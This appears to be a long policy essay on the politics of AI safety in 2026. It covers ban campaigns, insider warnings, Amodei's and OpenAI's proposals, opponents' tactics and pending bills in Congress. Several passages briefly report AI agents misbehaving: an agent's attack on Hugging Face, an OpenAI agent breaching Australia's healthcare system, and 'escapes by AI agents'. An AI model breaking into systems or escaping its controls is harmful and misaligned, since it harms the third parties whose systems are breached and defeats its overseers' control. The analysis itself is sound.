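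Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Both men said current models weren't an extinction threat. Coxon suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" as one of the costly steps companies might take, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

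Politicians responded within a week. Sanders and Steve Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, and the Democratic leaders in Congress called for urgent action. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that hasty rules would make the United States lose the race to China and that AI companies should police themselves. Trump called the risks to humanity a "hoax", while his vice-president, J.D. Vance, said that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop of their own accord. By the end of the month Trump had signed a voluntary safety agreement with the heads of several large AI companies.

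### Four explanations

| If the main cause was | The change should have come | And people should cite |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | After the big campaigns, or gradually as they recruited supporters | Campaigners, their letters or their proposals |
| Incidents | Soon after July 2026, with little before | The Hugging Face attack and similar events |
| Warnings from insiders | Soon after resignations and public statements | Researchers and company heads |
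| Discontent over jobs and data centres | As local disputes grew and elections approached | Employment, electricity and voters |

As an explanation, campaigning fits the British record best. ControlAI was already briefing lawmakers when the Lords held their debates, and it helped Sobel draft the March amendment, before any agent attacked Hugging Face. Campaigning fits the American record less well. A burst of official activity followed the 2023 letter, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the letter and GPT-4 the same month, so officials would probably have turned to AI anyway. PauseAI kept protesting through 2024 and 2025 while federal policy moved away from it. Defenders of this explanation could be right that persuasion takes years, as it did with drunk driving, but if the delay can be any length, campaigners can claim credit for whatever eventually happens.

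Elmore published some of her American examples in June, before the Hugging Face attack. In one, the same White House adviser, by then out of office, shared an opinion article in *The New York Times* with the caption "Yes". The article said that AI development should stop at once if the company heads' dire warnings were true. Elmore takes his caption as a sign that the Overton window had moved, but he could equally have meant that the company heads don't believe their own warnings.

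Few of the people who changed position credit campaigners. Amodei links to the 2023 letter only to say that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then". In his December speech, Sanders quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Amodei and Elon Musk, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. His choice of quotes is weak evidence against the campaigners' influence, since a senator would rather quote a Nobel laureate than a protest group even if the group had briefed his staff. Hinton and Bengio had also signed the 2025 statement, as had Bannon, so by September 2026 campaigners had brought together some of the people journalists and politicians turned to.

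From July onwards, the timing of AI incidents matches the shifts in the American debate. Sanders announced his bill about seven weeks after the attack. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: the attack, and the fact that since roughly the summer AI had been helping to build its successors much faster. Sanders cited incidents again in December, including what he called the first known breach of a government by a rogue AI system, in which an OpenAI agent got into Australia's healthcare system.

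But some of the change came earlier. In June, after Anthropic released its Mythos model, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The export-control order against Anthropic came the same month. More capable models seem to have worried people before any of them attacked a third party's computers.

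Roussel and colleagues offer a reason why an attack might change a government's mind. In their model, two rival states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Racing is the only stable outcome when the states are nearly level and each fears losing the race more than a catastrophe. As the perceived harm from losing control rises, a pause that both would keep becomes possible, and eventually each would pause whatever the other did. The Hugging Face attack presumably raised that perceived harm. The paper dates from May 2026, before the attack, and cites expert statements, government actions and polls as evidence that the perceived harm was already rising. One co-author, Anthony Aguirre, is from the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the appeals the paper cites.

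Amodei admits that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. An official who had never heard of loss of control over AI could have treated it as an ordinary security failure. Years of campaigning may have given officials another way to interpret it, and this is probably the best argument that the campaigners influenced Washington. Testing it would require asking officials what they had heard about superintelligence before July and comparing their reactions afterwards.

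Warnings from insiders got the fastest response, but earlier ones hadn't always done so. Company heads warned of extinction in 2023, and little progress followed for two years. Other researchers had left Anthropic and OpenAI over safety before Coxon did. His warning came weeks after the public learned of a real attack, and he called such incidents "warning shots" that made agreements to slow down more thinkable. Sanders had announced the ban bill five days before Coxon's warning, so the warning can't have prompted it. Amodei's essay came four days after the resignation, but Amodei didn't give the resignation as one of his two reasons.

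AI insiders matter a great deal as people to quote. Sanders told the Senate he was no expert and asked his colleagues to listen to those who were, including the head of a company he wants to restrain. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that developers' public talk of slowing down helps his proposal. An advocate of audits can quote the same people, and their statements support audits more easily than a ban.

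Discontent over jobs and data centres explains who was ready to listen. In December Sanders cited voters' opposition to data centres and the success of local ballot measures against them. In its report on the November essays, published in The Business Times as *‘Beyond our control’*, Bloomberg said that sweeping Democratic victories and growing public concern had made safety laws more likely. Brad Carson, whose Anthropic-backed group Public First Action advocates AI regulation, predicted in September that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 would be "for a pause of some kind".

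But this discontent was probably not the main cause, since Sanders moved on from data centres to superintelligence and told the Senate that his biggest worry was the future of humanity. Amodei proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net in June, but his case for slowing down is about control of AI systems. Discontent may have persuaded Sanders that voters would follow him on a subject he had other reasons to care about.

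The American evidence therefore suggests that the change in the second half of 2026 came mainly from more capable AI and the incidents it caused. Campaigners had more influence in Britain. In America they seem to have provided allies, and perhaps a way of interpreting events, but not to have determined when the change happened.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely. But he also asks for a law that would slow the frontier companies down.

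Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a company that builds a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also stop companies from going beyond set capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, though Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds. Such a law would impose a conditional pause, although he avoids the word, so he rejects only a general halt.

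A few hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The standard for the first threshold would be whether people can monitor the model. They favour measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Both men had warned in 2023 against trying to stop superintelligence, but they now wrote that they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its future. Altman called the idea "not a natural position for me", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They would still let companies build superintelligence, and would raise the limits as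 confidence in safety grew.

Bills in Congress are better evidence than these essays of whether the Overton window has moved, because the window concerns what politicians can support, and company heads don't face re-election. In September, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would reportedly let the government ask a court to block a model's release. Cruz is one of the senators Soares had heard describe AI regulation as a help to China. It seems that Republicans can now at least negotiate over a power to block dangerous models. A ban on superintelligence has made much less progress. Sanders plans to revive his bill when the new Congress meets in January, so the current Congress evidently won't pass it.

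Amodei may also have gained from the contrast with Sanders. A 90-day wait looks modest beside a permanent ban and 20-year prison terms. The early replies that Common Dreams (2026) collected show little sign of this, because they came from people who wanted more. Casar wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project feared that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The contrast should sway undecided legislators rather than ban supporters, and nobody had yet asked those legislators to vote on Amodei's plan.

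Contrast would help the audit advocate only if Anthropic also wanted the law that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that it does. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have preempted some state laws and let the government block only models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei now says that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Anthropic's lobbying on the next strong bill would show whether the company's position has changed as much as his essay suggests.

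In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 3 December, Zvi asks for a different clarification, which is whether Amodei would welcome an indefinite pause that bound every country. If so, he and the ban advocates disagree mostly about what is feasible. If he would oppose even that, he isn't a moderate member of their movement, and any credit they claim for his proposal is for something most of them consider inadequate.

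Amodei's record suggests that he was responding to AI itself. He asked for mandatory testing in June, a slower pace in September and a legal waiting period in November, and the first request came before both the Hugging Face attack and the Sanders bill. He also says that Anthropic's latest step, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, wasn't a response to any incident. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

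He gives campaigners no credit for his change of mind. He argues that researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of 2023, and that slowing down to study them would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two would now be useful. He has a reason to explain it this way, since otherwise he would have to say that the people who asked him to stop in 2023 were right.

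## How opponents use calls for a ban against milder regulation

Amodei said he didn't want a halt, but some of his critics were not persuaded. In September 2026 he stressed that "pacing" AI did not mean stopping model training, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Two days after his essay appeared, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, responded on CBS News that China would race ahead "if we just pause all development", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

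Opponents can describe any safety proposal as a step towards a ban, which lets them argue against the ban instead, and describe its sponsor as an ally of whoever wants one. It isn't always unfair to suspect that a proposal is meant to lead to a ban. Clare had recommended conditions that sound reasonable but can still stop a project, and a legislator who knew of that advice could sensibly ask what an audit law was for. Linking a sponsor to extremists takes less argument than showing that a proposal leads to a ban, because opponents need only point to a shared donor or a shared fear.

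Ban campaigners make both moves easier. How much they cost the advocate of audits depends on what opponents would have said without them.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, did not ban any kind of AI. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* said the bill did "remarkably little" and listed notifying the government, submitting a safety plan and protecting whistleblowers among its main requirements. But the bill would also have barred companies from releasing models that still posed an "unreasonable risk" of dangerous use, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, which welcomed the bill's veto, called it "sweeping" and said it also included identity checks on data-centre customers,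 a new auditing industry with its own regulator, and a public computing facility.

Most of the opponents' objections had nothing to do with a ban. In an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Anjney Midha called the bill a "regressive tax" on innovation because large companies could afford the lawyers to shape its definitions. An industry coalition preferred federal rules in a May letter to legislators (SIIA, 2024), as did OpenAI (2024) in a letter of 21 August. Mozilla (2024) and two open-source AI organisations wrote to support the bill's aims and ask for changes that would protect open-source developers. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected in a letter on the House Science Committee Democrats' website that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation and discrimination.

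In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of organisations and individuals came closest to calling the bill a ban. They conceded that it would not ban any existing open-source model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They argued that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse a model, and that few companies would dare to publish one because anyone can modify a published model. This prediction about the bill's effects would be just as strong or weak if nobody had ever proposed a pause. Wiener denied that the bill would ban open-source releases.

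Other critics attacked the bill's supporters. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work, with "EA just doing EA things." In August 2024, Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* said that the AI safety movement "has pushed to pause AI research". It named the movement's rich donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud. The bill contained no pause, so here an opponent did use the pause campaign against a milder law.

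The *Reason* article didn't name the 2023 pause letter or mention Yudkowsky's TIME article from that spring, which called for a worldwide shutdown and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The coalition letter cited neither, though other opponents may have quoted them. *Reason* gave much more space to professors who feared for academic research and to start-ups that feared the cost.

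According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, supporters of the bill thought opponents were mainly presenting it as the work of "nanny-state Democrats trying to crush progress". They were delighted when Elon Musk endorsed it, because nobody could call him an enemy of progress. Musk had called for a halt by signing the pause letter. This evidently didn't make him less valuable as an ally, though few campaigners have his standing with technology investors.

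### Leading the Future

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the industry prepared for the next bill by spending on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's main donors were Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and it raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The network wants one national set of rules instead of different laws in each state.

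Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents and make sure their models don't create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The campaign's opening advertisement, in December 2025, said that he would let "dysfunctional bureaucrats" regulate AI and "crush innovation". It also said that groups funded by Bankman-Fried were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found that claim inaccurate, since Bores had only taken donations from people associated with effective altruism. The advertisement tried to discredit Bores by linking him to a convicted fraudster rather than to a ban campaigner.

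Leading the Future (2025) said it wanted members of Congress who don't "play ideological games" with the economy and national security. Its other opening advertisement, for a Texas Republican, didn't mention AI. The group may have doubted that defending AI companies would win votes.

Bores lost his primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but the Anthropic-backed Public First spent $15 million for him, so money alone can't explain the result. The table gives both groups' records soon after the November elections, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

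| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Largest setback | Republican Senate seat in South Carolina | Bores's primary |

Leading the Future's record is weaker than it looks. Many of its candidates held safe seats, and most of those in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Some winners may not act as it hopes. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails", and Byron Donalds, whom it helped become governor of Florida, backed state AI rules.

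The group also lost support because of the Bores race. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again. Wiener, whose bill the industry had fought in 2024, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

A campaign like this could still work by frightening legislators it never targets. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks that was its purpose. A legislator who avoided AI bills for this reason would be unlikely to admit it, so the group's election record can't show whether the campaign worked this way. But such a legislator would have feared the fate of Bores, who had asked for protocols and incident reports.

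### Preempting state laws

Federal preemption would remove such laws without opponents having to defeat the legislators who wrote them one by one. Republicans tried this with the moratorium that the Senate struck out in 2025, and the industry's draft bill of October 2026 would have done it in part. The Trump administration also favours federal rules over state ones (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

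Leading the Future argues that companies can't work under a "patchwork" of state rules and that the country needs a consistent framework to create jobs. Opponents of SB 1047 had already argued in 2024 that AI was a federal matter. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that by June 2026 some executives who had supported deregulation wanted formal federal rules because they found the administration's improvised controls on new models worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed.

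None of these arguments depends on pointing to ban campaigners. Some backers of preemption in Congress may also have cited them, but a company that operates in fifty states has reason enough to want one set of rules. Advocates can use the stated motive in negotiations, because an executive who wants predictable federal law might accept audits in return.

### "Hoax" and "treasonists"

In September 2026 opponents had an actual ban bill to attack, but the White House responded mostly to Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

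In several posts around 14 September, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and attacked Amodei by name. One post, which TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* printed in full, ended with "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reported that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them.

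According to another post, which appears in Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'*, people who warn about AI and people who oppose data centres are "the same people" who warned about climate change. This group is far broader than the supporters of a ban, since it includes residents who object to a nearby data centre as well as Amodei, whose company needs data centres.

Speaker Johnson told reporters that Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. On that reading, Trump rejected Coxon's forecast but left open whether AI needs rules. His remark about guardrails is hard to interpret so generously.

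*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported on 16 September that Sacks, who still advised Trump from outside the White House, had suggested that somebody "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. *Follow the Power*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, set out the case that it was orchestrated. *The Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted. Within 15 minutes of the post, staff from three safety organisations had shared it. Two of these organisations, Encode and the AI Futures Project, have received money from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

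The timing suggests that Coxon had spoken to the newspaper beforehand, and perhaps to some of the advocates, as someone who wants attention for his resignation might. It doesn't show that anyone told him to resign, and the newsletter admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Even so, the accusation resembles what Leicht had feared, because it presented several organisations as one campaign on the basis of shared donors. The list included Encode, which doesn't ask for a ban.

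Conservative commentators then described Amodei's plan as close to a global halt. He had proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and eventual cooperation between governments. Dossier, a conservative newsletter, called this "unilateral disarmament" and said that the "doomers" wanted "a U.N. for AI" and a climate-style treaty with China. Yet Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced AI technology, and the Chinese state-backed newspaper *Global Times* accused him of a "Cold War" mentality.

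The description was partly fair, since Amodei did want to slow AI down to gain time for safety work, as Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* reported. Opponents could have accurately called his plan a slowdown and argued against it on that basis.

### The opponents' reasons

Opponents give several reasons for resisting AI rules, and most of them would still apply if no one were calling for a ban. The most common is competition with China. Vice-President Vance warned of an AI arms race, and Sacks said that China was unlikely to halt its own work. This is a serious objection to a pause that would bind only American companies, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, but a weak objection to incident reporting, which takes some staff time and doesn't stop anyone from training a model. As an objection to a 90-day wait before release, it falls somewhere in between, and its strength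 depends on how close Chinese companies are to catching up.

Another worry is capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. Vance said that so many AI companies asking for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). SB 1047 was designed to avoid this problem by covering only models that cost more than $100 million, and OpenAI opposed it, which suggests that the company didn't expect to benefit. But a licence or a compulsory audit can favour companies that already have large legal departments. Trump assumed the opposite, that strong rules would ruin the companies asking for them.

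The regulatory capture objection applies more to audits than to a ban on superintelligence, because a ban would deny the largest companies the product they are racing to build. Advocates who drop the ban and ask only for audits therefore don't answer the objection, and may strengthen it.

Opponents also fear what governments would do with the power to enforce limits. The coalition against SB 1047 warned that a cost threshold would encourage the regulator to search companies' financial records. Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, compared the proposed controls on AI to the restrictions of the COVID pandemic. He accepted that some of the dangers are real but preferred to make companies legally liable for harm, although the coalition had objected to liability in SB 1047. This fear grows with the size of the demand, because checking a published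 safety plan involves little surveillance, while Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would need inspectors to monitor computing chips around the world.

A public call for a ban makes the arguments about China and surveillance more persuasive. Opponents can then use those arguments against milder bills if legislators don't notice how the bills differ from a ban.

### What a real ban campaign adds

If ban campaigners caused these attacks, we would expect opponents to have been much gentler before the Sanders bill. The table compares five proposals, none of which would have prohibited superintelligence.

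| Proposal | What opponents said | Ban campaign at the time |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | It would phase out open-source AI, and a doomsday movement was behind it | PauseAI's protests, but no ban bill in Congress |
| Bores's RAISE Act, in advertising from December 2025 | It would "crush innovation", and its author had suspect backers | *Statement on Superintelligence*, two months old |
| Federal review of new models, spring 2026 | Ninety days was far too long, and China would race ahead | No ban bill in Congress |
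| Body to test models before release, August 2026 | A "DMV for AI" that would let China win | Sanders had not yet announced his bill |
| Amodei's slowdown, September 2026 | It was a pause, disarmament and part of a hoax | Sanders's bill, nine days old |

The two proposals from the spring and summer of 2026 are the most informative because Sacks opposed them as modest measures, not as bans, and succeeded against at least one. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the White House considered a 90-day review of new models after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials, and that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected to the delay. In August, Sacks compared a proposed testing body, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, to the office where Americans queue for driving licences. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*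 (Freedom Bunker, 2026), an admiring account of Sacks's warnings, says that he had been accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture regulators since October 2025.

All five cases came after the 2023 letter, so they cannot show how opponents would have treated an audit bill if no one had called for a pause.

Rejecting a pause did not reliably protect Amodei either. Sacks and *Dossier* still claimed he supported a halt or something like it, though other conservatives described his position accurately. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, written for *National Review* after Amodei's November essay, called his proposals regulations and noted that they had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei's case is also unusual because the White House had already tried to label his company a security risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass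 surveillance and some military purposes, so Trump had reasons to attack him that were unrelated to pauses.

Calling for a ban probably does little extra harm with committed opponents, who attack milder proposals anyway, but it can do harm with people who haven't decided. When Leading the Future linked Bores to Bankman-Fried, a journalist could check the claim and report that it was wrong. If Bores had called for a ban, an advertisement could have said so truthfully, and he would have had to defend the ban before he could talk about incident reports. An organisation that has never called for a ban can deny having done so. The harm is greatest for an advocate who calls for both a ban and milder regulation under her own name.

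Real ban advocacy can also draw attention away from milder regulation. Raus, a conservative writer, criticised the Sanders and Sobel bills in a *Townhall* column but still said the United States needed a federal AI framework. He wanted the government to enforce existing laws against fraud and hacking and add narrow new rules where those fell short, which is less than most audit advocates want. He complained that talk of "total shutdowns" was crowding out that discussion, though most of his column was about the shutdowns.

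## Whether AI safety has become a partisan issue in the United States

The bill to ban superintelligence comes from the left, and the best-known critics of AI safety proposals, including Trump, Sacks and Johnson, are on the right. If safety rules as a whole become a Democratic cause, any that Democrats pass may be undone when they lose power. That happened to much of the Inflation Reduction Act, which Democrats had passed alone. On a smaller scale, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office.

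Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They still can't make law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block them, and Trump keeps his veto until January 2029 (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, 2026). If every member votes, Democrats need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. An advocate of audits therefore needs Republican votes, and she is less likely to get them if Republicans come to see audits as part of Sanders's programme.

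### The parties in December 2026

All the members of Congress named in news reports as backers of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act caucus with the Democrats. They include Sanders, Casar, Ansari and, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Ro Khanna of California. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that the bill's supporters want it to be a priority for Congress and for Democratic presidential candidates in 2028.

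Democratic leaders have been less specific. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, due to become speaker of the House in January, and Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, called for urgent action. Schumer's spokeswoman has since promised "comprehensive legislation" on the risks to national security, workers and consumers that would also keep America at the forefront of innovation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. That description could fit an audit law more easily than a ban. Democrats also haven't settled who will write the legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee, while some incoming chairs in the House have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' powers.

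Republican leaders oppose quick legislation but do not reject every safeguard. Johnson says he supports guardrails but wants companies to be responsible for them. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, accused Democrats of trying to "politicize" AI while he was negotiating a safety bill with one of them. Vance went further than most Democrats had when he said that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop, although he wanted them to stop voluntarily. The parties agree most readily about China. After a spy scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia in November, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill.

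WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that both men spoke to nearly 300 people at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September. Both attacked the power of technology executives, but they proposed different policies. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and hoped Trump and Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon told the audience "We're not doomers" and called for curbs on exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China, and for the removal of Chinese nationals from American laboratories. The two plans would be awkward to pursue together, since a treaty to pause AI requires China's cooperation.

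Bannon had nevertheless signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* a year earlier, so at least one prominent populist accepted a prohibition when it came without a new federal department or a Democratic sponsor. Other conservatives share the alarm about AI but do not endorse new restrictions. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, an advocate of limited government wrote in late 2025 that he shared Sanders's fears about jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies but doubted that new regulation would help.

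### Five milder proposals

Four of the five main federal proposals short of a ban have sponsors or negotiators from both parties.

| Proposal | Sponsors or negotiators | Main power | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits and incident reports; the commerce secretary can suspend dangerous work | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Companies must be able to shut systems down; the homeland security secretary can order it | Lieu plans to push it next year |
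| Senate AI safety bill | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | The government could seek a court order to block a release | No agreed text |
| Government testing bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Companies must submit models to the government for testing | Not passed |
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Kennedy (R) | Companies must have a kill switch, which they control | Blocked in the Senate |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, six weeks before Sanders announced his bill. The act grew out of a June draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan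 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte cited catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and American leadership as his reasons for the bill, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

The partnership then came under strain. The original text would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She also wants companies to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. The dispute they describe is over the contents of the bill,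 not the ban. If the ban had any influence, it may have strengthened the milder bill, because Casar had made recursive self-improvement one of his targets two months earlier. But Amodei had also raised it that September, and Trahan had less need to compromise after the election.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the Hugging Face attack. They did so days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), and before the Sanders announcement. In September, ten House members from both parties cited escapes by AI agents when they asked their leaders to speed up the pending oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Moran remained involved after the ban bill appeared, and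 in November he helped launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which he leads with two Democrats and which already has more than two dozen members.

The timing of the Senate talks fits a backlash better. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were making progress. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. The negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026)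 reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Sanders had announced his bill a week before the dispute surfaced and introduced it six days before the standstill became public, but Cruz blamed only the lack of agreement on the text. Brad Carson of Public First Action expected the parties to disagree about how easily the government could shut down a model and whether a safety bill should also cover liability and children's use of chatbots. Senators would have had to settle both questions even if nobody had proposed a ban.

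The bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, is the toughest of the five. The two senators proposed compulsory federal testing in 2025, a year before the ban bill, so the ban bill can't have inspired that proposal. Hawley has also joined the Democrat Chris Murphy in a bill to make companies liable when their AI agents hack someone. His record is evidence that a Republican can support strict rules, but it doesn't show that many Republicans will.

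John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for much less. He wanted companies to keep a kill switch that they, not the government, would control. He had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, saying it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day. RedState, a conservative site that sided with Paul, also quotes Thune on Democrats politicising AI and Johnson on catastrophes that appear before elections. Paul, Thune and Johnson did not mention the ban bill in these remarks, although Sanders had announced it thirteen days earlier. Kennedy said there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything".

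Among party leaders, Johnson came closest to citing a halt to oppose milder rules, in a CNN interview the weekend before the Kennedy vote. Lawmakers were urging him to pass safeguards, and he answered, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." Most of the pending bills contained no moratorium. Leicht fears this substitution, in which an official asked for audits rejects a pause instead. But Johnson went on to say that Congress would lose the race to China if it rushed to regulate AI at all, which suggests he would have refused the milder bills anyway. Amodei had called for a slowdown that same weekend, so Johnson may not have been thinking of Sanders.

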